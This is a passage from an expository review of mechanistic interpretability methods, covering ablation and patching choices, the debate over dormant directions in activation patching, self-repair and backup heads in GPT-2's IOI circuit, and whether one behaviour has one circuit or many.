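An unnatural state is harmless if what is unusual about it does not affect later layers. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) tries to detect harmful ones. It flags activity more than 2 units from the centre of its usual distribution, after adjusting for how much the activity usually varies, and classifies a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between outputs. This rule does not distinguish a large genuine effect from a large spurious one. The distance threshold is also a problem because such distances grow with the number of dimensions. If a head's activity had 64 dimensions and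 a normal distribution, ordinary values would typically lie about 8 units from the centre.

An intervention can fail Woodward's conditions when the claim is about the information in a component rather than the whole component. Wang and colleagues avoided replacing a head's output with zeros because later components may rely on its average output as a constant. If a researcher zeroes a head to test whether the name position it carries matters, the loss of that constant also affects the output, and this effect doesn't go through the position information, which violates M2. Replacing the head's output with its average over prompts that differ only in the name position avoids the problem.

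### Twelve neurons that hardly vary

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example of two replacements leading to different verdicts. The language model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the answer margin, which is the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's. Zeroing 12 selected MLP neurons cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The 12 selected neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect, and zeroing them cut the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions.

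Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those they had taken on other capital questions, and the margin changed by at most 1 per cent. Replacing them with their average over other questions also made almost no difference. The neurons' activity was typically 2.53 in size and typically differed from its average by only 0.12. Zeroing changed the neurons roughly 20 times as much as swapping did, so the result does not show that the network is insensitive to changes in them. They varied too little between questions to convey much about which capital was correct.

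The way Yavuz chose the neurons helps to explain this. Yavuz ranked them by the effect of zeroing, which favours neurons that are strongly active on every question, because zeroing changes those most. The study also covers only one small model, one question format and interventions at the last token. In a second study, on two-step questions, substituting values from other questions did disrupt the answer.

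### Switches and dials

Woodward's notion of causal specificity helps to describe what these neurons do. A cause is specific to the extent that different values of the cause produce different values of the effect. A radio's tuning dial is a highly specific cause of what a listener hears because it determines which station is playing, while the on/off switch is less specific, since it determines only whether there is any sound.

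The 12 neurons resemble the switch. The model's full confidence depends on them staying at their usual level, but their small variations barely affect which answer it prefers. They are an enabling condition, which a process needs in order to work but which does not determine its result. A component that carries the content of the answer is more like the dial, because replacing its activity with activity from a question with a different answer should move the output towards that answer. Zeroing a component does not show which kind it is, since breaking either the switch or the dial can spoil the broadcast.

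Whether a component is an enabling condition depends on the set of prompts. The activity of a neuron that makes the model answer with a letter would be constant across multiple-choice questions, but it might vary if the set also included open questions. The neuron could then be specific to the form of the answer. Enabling conditions can still be part of a mechanism. For example, an account of how a bicycle moves should include its bottom bracket, even though the bracket isn't needed to explain why the bicycle turned left.

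### Zeroing another task's circuit

A component may matter to a task only because it matters to every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this with six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They scored each model's components with two fast methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top tenth on at least half of 1,000 examples. For each task, they then took the accuracy lost by ablating its own circuit and subtracted the average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

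| Parts of the circuit | Scoring method | Gap with zeros (percentage points) | Gap with means (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

For most tasks, ablating a circuit of heads and MLP layers did more damage than ablating a similar random set, so the circuit is necessary by the usual standard. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage. The circuits overlapped heavily. Under EAP-IG, all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they typically covered only about 4 per cent of the important neurons on any one example.

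Replacing the activity with zeros or with means made little difference here, so a verdict does not always depend on the replacement. This is possibly because whole MLP layers carry much more information that varies between prompts than Yavuz's neurons did, and both replacements remove that information.

Being specific to a task is also different from being specific in Woodward's sense. A head that copies whichever word the prompt calls for could serve many tasks and still determine the answer in each. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may help models generalise. A small gap in their table therefore doesn't show that a circuit is merely an enabling condition. To test that, researchers would also have to swap activity between prompts within one task.

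### An output restored through a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching can restore an output through a part of the network that normally plays no role in producing it. They studied patches along a single direction, like those that distributed alignment search learns. If v is a direction of length 1, the patch changes only the amount of activity along v:

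patched = base + (source · v − base · v) v

The problem can appear in just two dimensions. Suppose a layer's activity is (1, 0) on the source prompt and (−1, 0) on the base prompt, and later layers depend only on the second coordinate. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts but cannot affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. The second could affect the output but is 0 on both prompts, so they call its direction dormant.

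For the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the source has coordinate 1/√2 along v and the base has −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 v = (1, 1) to the base.

| Direction patched | Resulting activity | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate (disconnected) | (1, 0) | 0, as before |
| Second coordinate (dormant) | (−1, 0) | 0, as before |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0, as before |
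| Diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch has an effect, and it works by creating a state that neither prompt produces. It is a legitimate intervention on the diagonal direction, but it violates M2 as a test of whether the network uses the information in the first coordinate, because the change reaches the output through the second coordinate.

Patching can even restore the output completely without changing the unit that normally carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that turns an input x into hidden activity (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Because h₂ is normally 0, the output equals x and the signal passes through h₃ alone. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0), the diagonal of h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5 and the restored fraction is 1, although h₃ has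 not changed.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the IOI task. Its hidden activity has 3,072 dimensions and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. They trained one direction in this layer, and another in the residual stream just after it, to switch the model's information about which name came first. The table gives the resulting fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the model favours the other name on average.

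| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" activity is activity that has no effect on the queries of the three main name movers. The residual-stream direction passes all three tests, while most of the MLP direction's effect depends on activity that cannot influence the output. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect does not require anything the layer has learned.

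They think dormant directions also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, they closely imitated ROME's edits by changing activity along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edits almost completely failed.

Another interpretation is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but consider it unlikely, because they argue that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

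### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activity naturally varies along disconnected directions, so a good direction may have a disconnected part. In the network with output 2h₂ + h₃, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along this vector gives an output of only 1.8, so the direction that carries the signal fails the test.

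That number depends on leaving the remaining vector unscaled. The vector is only about 0.45 long, but the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, changes the hidden activity to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so the direction of h₃ passes. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. The diagonal direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling gives the same vector. Wu and colleagues' specific counterexample therefore fails, but they are right that this test cannot identify the faithful direction in the small network.

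Patching the whole layer also failed to move the answer in the intended direction, so the case against the MLP direction in GPT-2 small does not rest on that test alone. Wu and colleagues object that the learned direction changed only 4.2 per cent of the model's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial. For example, it roughly halves if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent. But the normal logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7 per cent is about 1.6 logits, which is substantial for one layer.

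Their objection to the experiments on facts is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction could pass the test by making the model return the source prompt's answer, which would reveal little about how the model recalls facts in general.

The two teams agree on most of the IOI findings. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and changed about 70 per cent of answers with a direction in the residual stream, but 4 per cent with one in the MLP. The teams disagree about what to call the MLP result and how common such cases are. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) scores detection methods on cases constructed so that the harmful interventions are known. How often such interventions mislead researchers in ordinary use remains unsettled. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream,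 where signals from earlier components cannot bypass the patch, and checking what writes to and reads from any direction found.

### Matching the replacement to the claim

Different replacements test different claims, so no experiment could show that one replacement is right for every purpose. Researchers can choose one that fits their claim and then rule out the most likely mistake.

| Claim | Replacement | Check |
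|---|---|---|
| The network needs the component at its usual level | Zero, compared with the mean | Try levels in between |
| The task needs the component's information about the prompt | Mean or optimal constant | Compare with matched prompts |
| The component determines which answer appears | Activity from a matched prompt with another answer | See whether the output moves towards that answer |
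| The circuit is specific to the task | Zero or mean | Ablate other tasks' circuits |
| A direction carries a particular variable | Activity along that direction from a matched prompt | Patch the whole component, and try a direction fitted to scrambled labels |

The last check in the table comes from Eftekharizadeh, who also recommends measuring how much each intervention changes the activity, because directions of equal length can produce changes of very different sizes.

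Researchers could apply this advice to Yavuz's 12 neurons by moving them gradually from their usual level to zero. If the margin fell steadily, zeroing and swapping would differ mainly in the size of the change. If it fell only once the neurons had left their normal range, the 27 per cent loss would reflect an unnatural state more than how the model normally answers. The size of the change may also help explain why other components seem to take over after an ablation.

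## Do other components take over after an ablation, or were they opposing it all along?

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head and the model still gives the right answer. The model may never have needed the head. The head may have produced the answer in the intact network, with other components replacing it after the ablation. Or other components may have been counteracting the head, so that removing it also removed their opposition. These explanations support different claims about whether the head was necessary, but the right answer alone is not enough to tell them apart.

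### Backup heads and negative heads

Wang and colleagues came across compensation while checking whether they had found every name mover in the IOI circuit. They ablated all the known name movers at once and, to their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then repeated their path patching on the ablated network, identified the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the logits, and called them backup name movers.

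Some of these heads were already active before the ablation. In the intact network, four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two mainly copied the subject's name. The team guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so might encourage redundancy.

They had also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to names as name movers do but lower the logit of the name they attend to. They called these negative name movers and speculated that the heads help the model hedge, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

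In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the team removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9 per cent of its effect remained. In the IOI task, the head suppresses the name movers' prediction in the same way, so ablating the name movers leaves it less to suppress. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads.

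Backup heads compensate differently, as McDougall and colleagues found by examining how name movers influence the attention of later heads.

| Later head | Effect of the name movers on its attention to the name | What its attention does to the name's logit | Change after the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | More attention | Lowers it | Suppresses the name less |
| Backup | Less attention | Raises it | Copies the name more |

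Both changes raise the logit difference, but only the backup heads add support for the right name.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation in a larger model, a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. If Z is the layer's output, z′ its replacement, M the other components, m their values in the intact run, and Y the logit of the model's preferred answer, then

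direct effect = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y
total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y

The direct effect of an ablation is its effect when everything else is held fixed, while the total effect is its effect when later layers can change in response. This definition of "direct" is stricter than the one in Wang and colleagues' path patching, which allows MLP layers to change.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage when later layers could respond than when they couldn't, even though the ablation could disrupt those layers too. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the right answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

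Late MLP layers also responded. In the intact network they lowered the logit of the preferred answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance. Almost all of the response there came from MLP layers that now lowered the answer's logit less.

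DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training sometimes breaks a component, which would make spare capacity useful, but they did not test this.

They also gave a toy model that separates the two kinds of response. A component x copies an input u, and the output is y = x + f. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged for two simple choices of f.

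- Erasure: f = −x. The output is 0 before and after the ablation.
- Self-repair: f is 0 while x = u, and u otherwise. The output is u before and after.

In both cases x has no total effect. With erasure, its contribution never reached the output, whereas with self-repair it did, and f replaced it after the ablation.

### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads. They also used up to a million tokens of ordinary text rather than one task. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

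Many heads in later layers showed self-repair across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete. For the same head, it varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes more than compensated for the ablation.

Part of it came from a step that researchers often treat as a technicality. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so S falls to S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

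change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 per cent change in scale has made up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5 without any other component taking over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they consider this a rough guide. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed, because zeroing a head can change the length of the residual stream especially strongly.

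Another part of the repair came from individual MLP neurons that oppose a head. For example, if an early component adds x to a logit and a later one that depends on it subtracts 0.7x, zeroing the first removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. On any one token, a few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

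Rushing and Nanda also found evidence of genuine backups. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the earlier heads move the names and then remove the cue. Other heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, did not seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda thought it unclear whether to call a component important or irrelevant if it has a large direct effect but other components fully make up for its loss.

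### Backups as dormant parts

In 2026, two teams gave conflicting answers to that question. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, hold that damage can activate a dormant backup. Their method starts from a set S of components that the researcher already knows, such as the three main name movers. It gives every other head u the score

score(u) = E(u with S removed) − E(u with S present)

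where E is the size of the change in the model's output when u is ablated. E covers all the logits, gives more weight to likely tokens, and ignores any shift that raises every logit equally. A high score means that a head matters more once S has gone. Scoring the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small takes only 283 evaluations of the model, far fewer than testing every pair of heads.

Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements of the intact network cannot find a perfectly dormant backup. Let q be 1 when S is present and 0 when it is absent. Components b and n are both active, with a value of 1, and the support for the answer is

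q + (1 − q)b

While q is 1, this expression equals 1 whatever the value of b, so neither ablating b nor adjusting it slightly changes anything. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the expression. Any score based only on a component's activity, the output's sensitivity to it, and the effect of ablating it alone must therefore be the same for b and n. Once q is 0, the support equals b, so ablating b can change it, while ablating n still has no effect.

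They tested the method on the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had identified, measuring how often a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give 0.5. Their score reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution method applied to the intact network. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage their removal caused, the result fell to about 0.40. The method therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does.

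Adding its eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups also reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, where incompleteness is the gap between how the circuit and the whole model respond to losing the name movers. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50. But choosing the heads with the largest effects after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effects, lowered it to 0.18, even though that ranking was much worse at finding the known backups. A lower incompleteness score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

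The proof also doesn't rule out other measurements of the intact network, and some of these worked well. One ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers, and scored 0.93. Another ranked them by their attention to the correct name and scored 0.96, although it requires knowing how name movers behave.

The real backups were also partly active before the ablation. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues recorded how the heads' direct contributions changed.

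| Heads | Intact network | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The backups already contributed to the right answer in the intact network, and their contribution roughly tripled after the ablation. The other heads, including the two negative name movers, accounted for slightly more of the compensation than the backups did. Together, these other heads had opposed the right answer in the intact network.

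### Compensators as counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that compensate for an ablation already have a fixed response to the ablated component, and that the ablation reveals this response rather than recruiting the components. A single ablation cannot test this because it shows only two states of the network, so they changed the component's signal by degrees.

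They took pairs of prompts with opposite answers. If a component's activity is a on one prompt and a′ on the other, and m is the midpoint, then its activity at dose λ is

a(λ) = m + (λ/2)(a − a′)

A dose of 1 is the normal activity, −1 is the activity from the other prompt, and 0 is the midpoint between them, which favours neither answer. If a neuron's activity is 5 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, the midpoint is 3, and setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −1.5, which more than reverses its signal. If its activity were 5 and 3, setting it to zero would be a dose of −4. The same ablation can therefore be a very different dose on different prompts, which may account for some of the noise in earlier studies.

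Their proposed law is that the contribution of a later component r changes in a straight line with the dose:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is how much the model's preference for the right answer falls when r's activity is swapped for its activity on the partner prompt, with the earlier component held at the chosen dose. "Own" is the part of r's contribution that doesn't depend on the earlier component, and γ is the strength of r's response to that component. Ahmad and colleagues call r a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive.

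They tested the law on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Of 81 later directions these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's fitted contribution on true statements was −1.06 at the normal dose, −0.33 at the midpoint and 0.40 at full reversal. This neuron opposed the right answer in the intact model, and its opposition faded as the signal weakened.

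The team fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. A curve through the same three doses predicted the new results better, although the curvature was small. The test is therefore good evidence that the response is smooth, but weaker evidence that it is exactly straight. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off.

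On the IOI task, they varied the dose for name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the ten later heads in the circuit. Seven fitted the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they changed 10.7's dose together with the name movers'. The last two, backup heads 10.1 and 10.6, showed no clear response.

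The word "counterweight" can mislead, because a negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens. The head need not have opposed them before the ablation. The seven counterweights include five backups and head 10.0, which is one of the three main name movers. Even the perfectly dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof would qualify, because its contribution, (1 − q)b, falls linearly as q rises. A good linear fit therefore does not show that a compensator was opposing the ablated component all along.

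### Measuring both responses at once

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the compensation on the IOI task into parts:

fall in logit difference = lost direct contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalisation

When the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that did most to retrieve the right name were ablated, the rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Copy-suppression heads accounted for 0.32 by suppressing the name less, other components contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed 0.14. In the intact model the suppression heads had subtracted 0.41, so the ablation removed more than three quarters of this suppression.

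Both responses therefore occur and are of similar size, at least in this model. The equation does not separate them cleanly, because "backup response" is the net change in every other head and MLP layer. It would include any MLP neurons that opposed the answer before the ablation and stopped afterward, like those Rushing and Nanda found, so some of the 0.51 may come from lost opposition rather than from components taking over.

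The balance also changed with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each. The 410-million-parameter model made up for slightly more than the full loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model made up for only about 0.12 logits. In the intact network, the smaller model's suppression heads had subtracted 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger model, so there was much more suppression for the ablation to reduce. The smaller model's other heads also offset far more of the remaining loss. On this task, a single ablation is therefore more likely to hide a component's contribution in a small model, and much of the evidence about circuits comes from small models.

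Compensation also occurs without ablation. When the team used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smaller model at low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

### Preemption, opposition and "necessary"

If a backup takes over when a name mover is removed, this is a case of preemption, because in the intact run the name mover produces the answer and prevents the backup from producing it. Under Halpern's modified definition of causation, a researcher can show that the name movers are causes by removing them while freezing the backups at their activity in the intact run. When Gong and colleagues did this, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups were not frozen.

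But their proof alone doesn't establish preemption. When q and b are each 0 or 1, the expression q + (1 − q)b is equivalent to "q or b", so preemption also requires a contribution, like component Q's in the two-component network, that the primary components suppress. McDougall and colleagues found a plausible candidate for this suppression in the name movers' effect on the backups' attention.

Opposition is more ordinary than takeover. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the early component raises the logit by x and also causes a later component to lower it by 0.7x. These two routes have opposite effects, like the cancelling routes in Woodward's account. Removing the early component lowers the logit by 0.3x, which is its true total effect, and no other component has replaced it. If the model still gives the right answer, either the component's net contribution was small compared with the model's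 lead for that answer, or other components were already providing enough support.

The two accounts give "necessary" different meanings. If a backup takes over after the ablation, whether the name mover counts as necessary depends on whether the researcher freezes the backup. If other components were already opposing the ablated component, its large direct effect overstates how much the model depended on it, because its presence also caused the opposition. It is therefore more informative to report the loss both with later components frozen and with them free to respond.

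Freezing later components cannot distinguish the two accounts. If researchers ablate the early component and freeze the later one, the logit falls by the full x whether the later one is an opponent that keeps subtracting 0.7x or a dormant backup held at zero. Ablating the later component alone in the intact network is more revealing, because this should raise the logit difference if the component is an opponent and leave it unchanged if it is a dormant backup. In Gong and colleagues' data, ablating one backup lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.05 in the intact network and 0.10 after the name movers had been ablated. The backups are therefore neither opponents nor fully dormant. They do part of their work alongside the name movers, which preempt the rest. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 fit the opposition account much better.

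### A threshold or a straight line

The two 2026 accounts predict different effects of partial damage. If damage switches a backup on, the backup's contribution should stay level until the name movers' signal falls below some threshold, and then rise. If the backup has a fixed response to the signal, its contribution should rise steadily as soon as the signal starts to fall.

Gong and colleagues ran such an experiment, scaling down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps and measuring how much ablating a backup then lowered the logit difference. The average reduction rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. This rise shows no sign of a threshold, which supports Ahmad and colleagues on this point. But these are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and backups that switch on at different thresholds could produce the same steady rise.

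Ahmad and colleagues measured each head separately, but at only three doses between the normal signal and the midpoint, and they too averaged over prompts. The teams also disagree on head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero, although they found reliable slopes for all ten heads when they used a different reference for the comparison. Gong and colleagues also removed head 10.0, but this cannot explain the difference, because 10.0 is in the same layer as 10.6 and cannot affect what it reads. The results more likely differ because of the choice between zeroing and swapping activity, or between measuring direct and total effects.

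To decide between the accounts, a researcher could reduce the signal from heads 9.6 and 9.9 in many small steps, holding the final normalisation fixed, and record the contributions of the same later heads on each prompt separately. Those heads' contributions in the intact network matter as much as how the contributions change as the signal falls.

| Contribution in the intact network | Response as the signal weakens | Interpretation |
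|---|---|---|
| About zero | Level, then a rise past a threshold | A dormant backup that damage switches on |
| Zero or positive | A steady rise | A backup that the name movers hold back by degrees |
| Negative | A steady rise | Opposition that fades with the signal |

A straight line would be evidence against a switch, but it would not rule out preemption. A component that the name movers suppress gradually is still a backup, because it contributes more when they contribute less.

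## Does a behaviour have one circuit or many?

Backup heads are one reason to doubt that a behaviour has a single circuit. A stronger reason is that repeating a circuit search often produces a different circuit. For the IOI task in GPT-2, one team found two circuits that share about 4 per cent of their connections, and each picks the right name every time. Whether the network therefore has two mechanisms depends on what makes mechanisms distinct, which philosophers have debated since the 1960s.

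### Multiple realizability

Multiple realizability is the idea that different underlying structures can carry out the same function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1967 against the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Humans, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their brains differ greatly. If pain were a single kind of brain state, all these animals would have to share it. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as economics. A state with many physical forms may be definable in physical terms only as a long list joined by "or", and such a list is unlikely to appear in a law of physics.

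Critics later asked what counts as a different realizer. Lawrence Shapiro pointed out that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one remove corks in the same way, so the difference in metal is irrelevant. He argued that if two devices differ in ways that matter to the job, they will have few interesting laws in common. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale added that philosophers had described mental states coarsely and brains finely, which makes a mismatch almost inevitable. By contrast, Ken Aizawa argued that different arrangements can produce exactly the same result, because changes in one part of a system can offset changes in another.

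Bechtel and Mundale's point applies to circuits. "Finds the indirect object" is a coarse description, while a list of a thousand connections is very fine-grained, so we should expect many such lists for each behaviour even if the network works in only one way.

Realizers can differ in three settings:

- **Across networks.** Models in the GPT-2 and Pythia families appear to use different circuits for IOI.
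- **Across inputs.** A single network might handle prompts that begin "Mary and John" differently from prompts that begin "John and Mary".
- **Within one network on one input.** Biologists call this degeneracy, the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. In the genetic code, for example, several different triplets specify the same amino acid.

Terence Horgan raised the last possibility for brains in 1993, writing that "multiple realizability might well begin at home", even in one person at one moment. Carrie Figdor has since argued that neuroscientists rely on degeneracy to explain why the same task can activate different brain areas in different people, or in one person at different times. Of the three possibilities, degeneracy is the most serious problem for calling a circuit "the mechanism", because the rival circuit would be present in the same run the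 researcher is explaining.

Two searches may return different circuits for at least three reasons. The circuits may be overly detailed descriptions of one mechanism, the network may contain several mechanisms, or the search may have selected arbitrarily among connections that have little effect.

### Every circuit in a small network

Researchers can check every circuit in a small enough network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations of the network's behaviour in two ways.

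One study ran every possible subset of a network's neurons and connections as a network of its own, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. It then searched for ways to interpret the neurons in each of the 85 as logic gates such as AND and OR. It found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

XOR can be built from simpler gates as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". A search that started from these two algorithms found that both fitted the network, in 159 places altogether, each with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

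As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the team skipped the densest circuits. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

These totals overstate the number of rival mechanisms. The team did not require circuits to be minimal, so adding an idle neuron to a working circuit produces another working circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so many different gates give the same outputs on all of them. Even so, the causal test failed to distinguish between the two algorithms, and that result does not depend on how circuits are counted.

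*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* is a follow-up study of similar small networks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Simpler tasks reduced the networks to one causal pathway but increased the number of redundant circuits, so counting circuits is a poor way to count mechanisms.

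### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Researchers can't enumerate every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target.

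The team varied only how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a control that drew words from all four in proportion to their frequency. They ran a greedy circuit search three times for each model in each condition, with fresh words each time. With five models and five conditions, this gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from the same frequency band had little overlap, which shows that most of the variation came from repeating the search. The circuits did show some signs of specialisation. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than circuits for common ones. Circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits shared an average of 38.5 per cent of their combined connections if they came from the same band and 36.6 per cent if they came from different bands.

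To find out whether the differences mattered, the team started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition.

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the same condition

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97 per cent. It was 81 per cent in the smallest model, which was poor at the task. The added connections scored zero by themselves. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the core and a full circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization, because the circuits look different but seem to compute the same thing.

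The matching condition still had a small advantage of roughly 2 to 3 points in each model. The team attributes this to resampling, because the advantage almost disappeared when they replaced activity with zeros. But zeroing left the three largest models almost unable to do the task, so there was little performance to compare. With averages instead of zeros, the advantage in those three models was 5 to 7 points but not statistically significant. Slight specialisation therefore remains possible.

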